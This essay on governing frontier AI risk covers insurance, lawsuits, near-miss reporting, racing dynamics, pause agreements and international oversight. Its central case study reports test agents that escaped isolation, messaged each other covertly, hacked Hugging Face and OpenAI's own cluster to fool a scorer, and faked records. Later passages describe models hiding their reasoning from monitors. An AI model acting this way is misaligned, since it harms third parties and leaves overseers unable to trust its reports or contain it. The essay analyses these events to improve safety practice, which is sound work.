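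Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State officials have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. One insurer's wording covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could be denied cover for a claim because somebody wrongly accused it of using AI. Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so their holders may not know whether they are covered until they make a claim.

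A few firms sell policies specifically for AI, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. These terms would leave out much of what could go wrong with an AI agent.

The developers themselves can buy more cover, but not nearly enough. In October 2025, OpenAI reportedly had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, or 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. It was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident.

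Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They lack records of past losses and cannot easily see how customers use AI. Their business also depends on covering many risks that rarely cause losses at the same time, but one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry is exaggerated and expect a market to develop as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses, but the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

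For now, compulsory insurance could in effect ban a new model. If a law required $3 billion of cover, OpenAI might have to raise nine-tenths of that from its own investors. Weil would see this as the system working as intended, because people with money at stake would have to judge whether the model was safe. But they would be considering only the first $3 billion of any loss.

### Asking a judge to act first

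Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but they can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, beforehand. An injunction does not depend on whether the company could pay for a disaster. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026 ask for injunctions against AI developers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which he called "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI ran its tests (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He accuses the company of breaching the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a whole community. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified (CBS News, *California AG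 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, though the court might count them differently. The injunction the state is seeking matters much more than the penalty. It would require OpenAI to monitor its systems and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

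Four days earlier, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same law. The nonprofits want the court to ban each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). They rely partly on the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

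The nonprofits must first show that they can sue, because this law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so theirs is plausible. Persuading a judge to halt most of an industry over harm that has not yet happened will be much harder.

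The ban they want would also keep the leading company in front, since its rivals could not build models better than their own current best. Foreign developers would be free to continue. If "current" includes unreleased models, companies could go on using the internal systems that worry their own employees. A judge would also need some way to compare capability when a new model was better at one task and worse at another.

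Both cases are at an early stage. No order was in force against the five companies on 13 November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. By 17 November, no court had ruled on California's allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida's September request for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight was also pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

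California's request is probably the easiest for a judge to grant and enforce. It concerns tests that have already gone wrong, and a court-appointed expert could check whether OpenAI had isolated its test computers. Nobody could yet give a court the same assurance about a model's values.

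## What do companies and governments learn from a near miss?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns an attack that did little lasting damage. Developers and governments have to learn from near misses like this one because they can't undo an irreversible failure. For that to happen, someone has to notice the event and report it without fear of punishment. An independent investigator then has to examine it, and the lesson has to reach other companies.

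### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also offers to the public, and the other was an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

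*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attacking agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data.

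OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, was that the agents were trying to get the test answers, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' written reasoning, found a different main motive. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the code for any task without solving it. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

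The correction matters because a company fixes the problem it thinks it has. If OpenAI had relied on its first account, it might have hidden the answers more carefully, and the agents would still have had a reason to attack.

Impossible tasks made the problem worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. But of 533 agents using the message board around the time the attack began to spread, over 90% soon joined the attack.

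Separately, agents broke into OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 19 July they had full administrator control of one cluster and had changed its settings in a way that may have exposed part of it to the internet. This break-in was arguably the more worrying of the two, because the cluster supported the isolated environments in which OpenAI's models work. A developer that loses control of such computers may also lose its means of containing a model.

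### Missed warnings

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled July's breakdown did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and taken control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
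| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security alert showed unusual account activity | Staff investigated, began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI learned about the attack on Hugging Face a week late, after it had peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

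The technology to catch the agents therefore mostly existed. But OpenAI had no rule requiring these tests to be monitored, and the team that saw the first signs in May had no way to make sure the right people understood those signs.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. It first offered them two days in its offices, then let them return twice with more data, for six days in all. They studied about 1,300 records of agents' work and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

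OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and agreed to seven questions. The terms excluded the warnings in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own cluster, the quality of its safeguards and its response. The investigators could not run the internal model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

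The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI analysts that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Agents had also deliberately faked actions in at least 7% of the records, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

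I think the findings about motive are still fairly reliable, because the agents explained themselves often and openly. The investigation is much weaker evidence that nothing worse happened, since it didn't cover the period when agents had the most control over OpenAI's computers.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that, while drafting and editing their report, they considered whether it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

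### What OpenAI and governments changed

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. The most severe alerts summon staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

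OpenAI locked away the internal model and paused some training. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. Zvi also mentions that OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded evaluators", so outsiders may see more of the next incident than they saw of this one.

Governments have mostly responded with investigations and lawsuits under existing law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its role, would require developers to report a loss of control, but Congress has not passed it. One of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, complained to The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. California does require some reports, but its narrow definition of a loss of control probably would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

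### How aviation learns from mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons with the whole industry. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

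The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that can demand evidence, investigates aviation accidents. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts, but the board decides what caused the accident. It can't fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause in a suit for damages, so companies have less reason to fight those conclusions.

| | American aviation | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
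|---|---|---|
| Who hears of a near miss | NASA, in confidence | Often only the company; a state if the event meets a narrow definition |
| Protection for those who report | No penalty for most unintentional violations | Protection from retaliation for some staff; little for the company |
| Who investigates | An independent board with legal powers | The company and the outsiders it invites; regulators looking for violations |
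| How the lesson spreads | NASA and the board publish it; the FAA can order changes | Company reports, journalism and volunteer databases |

The AI Incident Database, for example, lists the attack as incident 1604 and compiles its entry from articles and company statements. The database is a useful index, but it cannot include a near miss that nobody has made public.

Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that executives at other AI companies were demanding details of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, but left out the exact instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026). Without those instructions, a rival cannot easily check whether its own tests might provoke the same behaviour.

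On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's first announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute began a routine hacking test of its own. It later identified 19 occasions when models went beyond what the test allowed. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The institute had very little time to redesign its test, but a detailed warning would have given it a better chance of doing so.

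OpenAI was quick to report a software flaw that the agents had used. It told the maker of the shared service on 6 July, so that the maker could protect other customers. Software companies have long had customs for reporting flaws in code, but AI developers have no equally established way to report how a model behaved.

Punishment is harder to get right. OpenAI's own count of how often it lost control of agents could now increase the penalty California is seeking, so other companies may count less carefully. Yet a company should not escape responsibility for attacking someone else's computers just because it reported the attack promptly.

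Aviation's distinction between violations and accidents suggests a compromise. A developer that quickly reported a near miss inside its own systems could get confidentiality and protection from fines, but outsiders could still sue over any harm they suffered. These protections should not cover a company that conceals an event or ignores the same fault twice. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that companies log every such incident and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. Keeping reports confidential would make those logs more complete.

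### When people mistake luck for safety

Even a well-reported near miss can make people more reckless. In one experiment from *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager much more favourably after the lucky escape than after the failure, and almost as favourably as after the success.

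In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on or wait. They learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and that driving through one had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Driving therefore meant a 38% chance of losing the rover. Half the participants also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of them drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

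The rover's survival through several storms was some evidence that its wheels were strong. But if the 40% figure was right, a rover would survive three storms about 22% of the time by luck alone. The participants also had nothing real to lose, so the effect may be larger or smaller at an AI company.

Luck may have played a part in July too. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified in the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day, but nobody knows how much further the agents would have got if the coordinators had kept running.

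In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people became more careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, rather than one they had avoided. People have described the July attack both ways. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* said it was somewhat reassuring that the safeguards had failed in a research setting, not in a public product.

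Some evidence supports Engadget's view. OpenAI found that the instructions and software in its public chatbot could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers during this test. That is reassuring about the chatbot, but much less so about internal deployment, where developers often remove those protections.

### Filing plans before a crisis

Aviation built its safety system after many crashes. Mengesha argues that AI institutions may not be able to learn this way, because an AI failure could do more harm and leave less time to respond. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry of response plans. A government body would publish scenarios, such as a model escaping from its developer. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and public agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what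 resources they would commit. The government body would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The aim is for each organisation to know what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to prevent a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players did not know how much warming would trigger the disaster, partly because they no longer expected others to contribute.

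A registry might have helped in July. If every developer had promised to search its own records within a day of any reported attack by unidentified AI agents, OpenAI might have found its connection to the Hugging Face attack on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced it, instead of on the 20th. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but the agents did not gain full control of OpenAI's cluster until the 19th. The search would not have required anyone to guess beforehand that agents might attack a company to learn about a test scorer.

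Companies are reluctant to commit themselves, so Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or government contracts. Regulators would also need to run surprise drills, because a company could file an excellent plan that its staff had never practiced.

### Borrowing from bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) draws instead on Basel III, the rules that banking regulators drew up after the 2008 financial crisis. Those rules address both the weaknesses of individual banks and the dangers that build up across many banks at once. Similarly, a trick that defeats one AI developer's safeguards may work against several others.

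Mehta's system would cover models that developers use internally. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, security breaches and signs of lost control to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a specialist group with prepared emergency measures. These groups would be independent of the company concerned, so a warning could reach its rivals without the company having to send it.

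The second part of the system demands stronger safeguards for riskier models, much as Basel III makes banks with riskier assets hold more capital. One measure of risk is:

Computing power at risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. On scales from 0 to 1, A describes how independently the model can act, and R describes how many people and systems it could affect. A high score would lead to tighter network isolation, more audits or slower deployment. Two other measures cover how thoroughly experts have tested the model and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would also tighten if the whole industry were advancing unusually fast.

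The July attack exposes a weakness in this formula. A model with C = 100 and A = 0.9 scores 1.8 if its developer keeps it isolated and sets its reach, R, at 0.02. If the model then escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score jumps to 45. Mehta would set a minimum R for very capable models and recalculate the score whenever their reach changed, but OpenAI did not know that its agents' reach had changed. For a model that is good at hacking, it would be safer to set R at the reach it would have if containment failed, which gives a score of 45 from the start.

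Mehta presents the system as a voluntary pilot that could later become law. Neither of the two American agencies he suggests as coordinators can currently require companies to report AI incidents.

### Will a smaller failure come first?

Learning from near misses depends on a weakness causing a survivable failure before an irreversible one. Suppose a weakness is ten times as likely to produce a near miss as an irreversible failure. The chance that a near miss comes first is then 10 in 11, or about 91%. For three such independent weaknesses, the chance that all three produce a near miss first is about 75%. If people notice only half of the near misses, the chance that they notice one from each weakness before it causes an irreversible failure is about 58%.

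Better monitoring improves those odds, but only if near misses are common. They may be rare for an AI system that waits until it expects to succeed. The July agents did not wait, but OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble the July incident.

A repair can also make the next fault harder to see. On 6 July, OpenAI's rebuilt service blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, so the repair appeared to work. Less than two days later, agents had reached the internet again by another route. They also built a new message board that was less obvious than the old one.

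Suppose a company's systems have ten weaknesses and its monitors can detect attempts to use eight of them. If the company repairs those eight, its alerts fall to zero, but two weaknesses remain and it will get no warning about either. Managers who took the lack of alerts as a sign of safety would be making the rover drivers' mistake. The case is also a practical example of Perrow's worry that nobody can foresee every way a complex system may fail.

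OpenAI's new monitors depend heavily on what models write while reasoning. In July, agents faked records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Mills's sources have since described newer models that sometimes disguise theirs. Monitors that would have caught the July attack may therefore miss an attack by a later model.

After a near miss, a developer should look for other routes to the same outcome before it resumes work, and should restart with fewer agents and closer monitoring. A developer can also create harmless near misses on purpose. OpenAI is adding decoys to its systems that raise an alarm when an agent interferes with them, so it can discover a dangerous tendency before harm occurs. This works only if the agents cannot recognize the decoys.

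## Can one company or country be careful alone?

OpenAI's decoys and monitors cover only its own agents. If OpenAI slowed down until it trusted these defences, its rivals could carry on, and one of them might cause the failure OpenAI had avoided.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to be the first to build a system capable of an irreversible failure. The careful company's system would have a 2% chance of causing one and the careless company's a 20% chance, so the total risk is 11%. If the careful company withdraws and its rival changes nothing, the total risk rises to 20%. If the rival halves its own risk because it no longer has a competitor, the total falls to 10%. Withdrawing therefore reduces the total risk only if it makes the rival much more careful.

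### How much safety would rivals give up to win?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

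A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which is 0 if a team does not mind who succeeds and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the *n* teams settle at this level of risk:

Risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

If two teams start with safety at 0.8, and µ and *e* both equal 1, either team can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by lowering its safety by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to that team, so it gains 0.008. It loses only 0.005, because its AI becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway. The other team has the same reason to cut safety, and both continue until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The risk of disaster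 is then 50%, and each team expects half of what it would have got if both had stayed fully safe.

With five teams, the risk is 80%. It falls to 40% if µ is 3, because cutting corners then helps a team less, and to 60% if enmity is halved instead. The teams are less safe when they know more about each other. If the two teams in the example learn each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader gives up just enough safety to stop the other from trying to overtake. When their skills are close, the leader gives up nearly all of its safety.

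Armstrong and colleagues treat all teams alike, but we can also use their model to work out what happens if one team commits to full safety. In a race between two teams, the other team can then win while taking smaller risks. Its best choice is to raise its safety to about 0.82, and the total risk falls from 50% to about 12%. With five teams, the remaining four still race each other, so the total risk falls only from 80% to about 75%.

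The model assumes that there is a single winner and that nobody learns from near misses, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they suggest that one company's restraint does the most good when that company has few close rivals and cannot easily break its commitment. Frontier AI has more than two serious competitors, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among American developers that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage.

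### What rivals could agree to

The possible agreements run from promises that companies can make tomorrow to institutions that would take years to build.

| Agreement | What someone must verify | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Promises conditional on rivals' promises | Each rival has really slowed down, including in secret projects | Outsiders working in the company notice a training run, or a surprisingly strong model appears |
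| Common safety standards | Each company ran the required tests and kept its safeguards on | Gaps in the records, or an incident the safeguards should have stopped |
| A halt at a set capability | Test results for internal models, and the use of large computing clusters | Chips and electricity in use that declared work does not explain |
| A joint international project | No member or outsider is running a second project | Missing chips, or researchers whose work nobody can account for |
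| An international inspectorate | Where advanced chips are and what they are computing | A refused visit, or records that do not match a site's power use |

In June 2026, Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. According to Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, companies would need a way to check that nobody was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

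Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their word by carrying on. One of them has to be confident enough to pause first. If a company would gain 10 from a joint pause and lose 30 by pausing alone, it should pause only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. Verification helps by raising that confidence. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, but no company could be sure that the others would, and none paused.

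Support for a slowdown is much broader now. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for one (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They were responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes outside evaluators inside every company, then common limits among developers in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any such limits.

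Amodei has since made the June promise less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legal speed limits instead. He may mean only an indefinite or general stop, but a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's promise would want to know if that is what he means.

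### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Companies that turn their promises into an agreement may break American competition law. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that judges weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could fall into this second group because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

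Safety may not be a defence even if a judge considers the reasons. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the law. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

The features that make a pause believable also make it legally dangerous, because a duty to notify rivals, a system for checking them and a penalty for leaving are all evidence of an agreement. Companies run much less risk if each decides for itself under public pressure. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that his company need not wait for an exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Separate decisions are probably enough for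 sharing test methods, but not for a halt that rivals could rely on.

Congress could solve the problem by requiring developers to stop at a stated capability, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to do this soon. He suggests that the federal competition agencies, which are already reviewing their guidance on collaboration, explain how they would treat safety agreements, but he does not want a general exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a good reason for caution, which is that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He doubts that the industry should police itself. An industry body could write the tests, as INPO writes standards for nuclear plants, but someone with no stake in which company leads should decide when a halt begins and ends.

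### Stopping at a line

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have designed a halt of this kind, which Felstead summarises. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They all resume work once the danger has been investigated and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Capability itself is the hardest part to verify. Inspectors can look for a large training run, but a company may also improve a model through many small changes or by giving it more computing power while it runs. A model that can detect when it is being tested might pass when it should fail. The agreement would therefore need a second trigger that is easier to measure, such as how much computing power a company uses for automated AI research.

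Amodei ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest, followed by common tests before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder, and a limit on the overall rate of progress would be hardest. DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* reports that he compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison shows why both sides might accept a limit, but it understates how hard verification would be, because satellites that could count missile silos can't observe what a model is able to do.

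### One project, or many projects under inspection

Governments could instead merge the leading efforts into one international project. In the racing model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%, and going from two to one removes the race. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last merger, but that merger also leaves a single group in charge of the technology. A single project would require the United States and China to share their best work, which President Trump has ruled out. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

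An inspectorate would let countries keep separate projects. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a stronger body for AI that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. It recommends involving the UN so that the body's authority does not rest on one group of countries.

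AI inspectors would have to track advanced chips, which few factories can make, and the large data centres that house them, because they could not count copies of a model the way nuclear inspectors weigh plutonium. They would also need the right to visit undeclared sites. Before the 1991 Gulf War, nuclear inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

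Public evidence can help find such places. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposes an international monitor, independent of developers, that would look for AI systems operating outside human control. The paper accepts that public evidence alone could not detect this in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold many of the most useful records. The racing model suggests that inspectors who gain access to those records should tell rivals whether a company has kept to its limits, but not how close it is to overtaking them.

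### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, which China's one-page statement mentioned too.

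Neither the United States nor China published the details needed for their AI incident channel to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the American announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate safety regulation. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi called on both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

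| | Announced | In writing | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue and an incident channel | Both, in the White House fact sheet; the channel also in China's statement | Start date, which incidents count, what each side shares |
| November | Humans involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Xinhua's report of Xi's general call for human control | Which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, who checks |

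Neither government has publicly explained how the military agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. An earlier, narrower pledge was better documented. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

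The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, Chinese commanders might think the American government had ordered it. A quick call could correct them, but only if the company had noticed the escape and told its government. The channel does not slow anyone's development, though, and Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

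He argued that the United States is at least a year ahead and should stay there. If he is right about the lead, American developers could delay a dangerous step by several months and still be ahead, as long as they all did so. China has its own suspicions. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which makes it harder to persuade Beijing that an inspectorate counting chips would benefit both countries.

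### An authority that nobody can remove

An institution strong enough to stop every dangerous project might also be strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it. It could then cause an irreversible failure itself, and unlike a reckless company, it would have no rival and no regulator above it.

Bostrom set out the case for such an institution in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If that technology let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people using ordinary materials, he argues, a society could protect itself only through "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", perhaps set up before the discovery. He presents this as one consideration among several and discusses the danger of tyranny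 at length.

Critics reply that surveillance may be unnecessary, because vaccines and protective equipment could make an engineered virus survivable. They say it may also be insufficient, because a government able to watch everyone might use that power to protect itself rather than the public, and states often fail to adopt policies that experts have recommended for generations. Bostrom's defenders answer that a remedy has to reach people before the weapon does. A vaccine may take months to make and distribute, while a single release of a virus could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

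Training the most capable AI models takes large data centres, so inspectors can monitor it by watching a few hundred buildings and don't yet need to watch individuals. That would change if dangerous models became cheap to train or their weights spread widely, because almost anyone could then build or use one. Part of the reason to guard the weights now is to avoid needing much more intrusive monitoring later.

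An authority that reduces total risk at first can later increase it. Suppose AI carries a 1% yearly risk of irreversible failure for ten years. An authority would cut this to 0.4%, but would have a 0.3% yearly chance of turning into a permanent tyranny. Over ten years, it would lower the total risk of either outcome from about 9.6% to 6.8%. If researchers then learn to build AI more safely, and the risk without the authority falls to 0.2% a year, keeping the authority would do more harm than good even if it prevented every remaining AI failure, because the 0.3% yearly risk of tyranny would remain.

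Dividing the authority's powers would make it harder to capture. One body could inspect, another could order halts and a court could review the orders, but none of them should train or own a powerful model. The division should still allow urgent action. If three independent bodies each recognise a real danger 80% of the time, and all must agree before a halt, they will stop only 51% of dangers. If any one of them could order a 30-day halt, they would stop about 99%, and requiring all three to agree to an extension would limit the harm from a false alarm.

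An expiry date forces members to decide whether they still need the authority, though they may make it permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An AI authority's power to halt projects could lapse every five years unless a large majority renewed it, while inspections continued so that members knew what they were voting on. The authority's mandate should also be limited to training, security and dangerous uses. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) warns that foreign governments would use an international regime to restrict what AI systems may say. A narrow mandate would give them less room to do so.

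A right to leave is the hardest of these protections to get right, because a country can use it to escape a sound authority as well as a corrupt one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agreement could require a year's notice and keep inspectors in place until the last day, which would give the other members time to respond. A country leaving a joint project would also want a copy of the model it had helped to build, so the members would have to agree, before training anything, on who may keep the weights.
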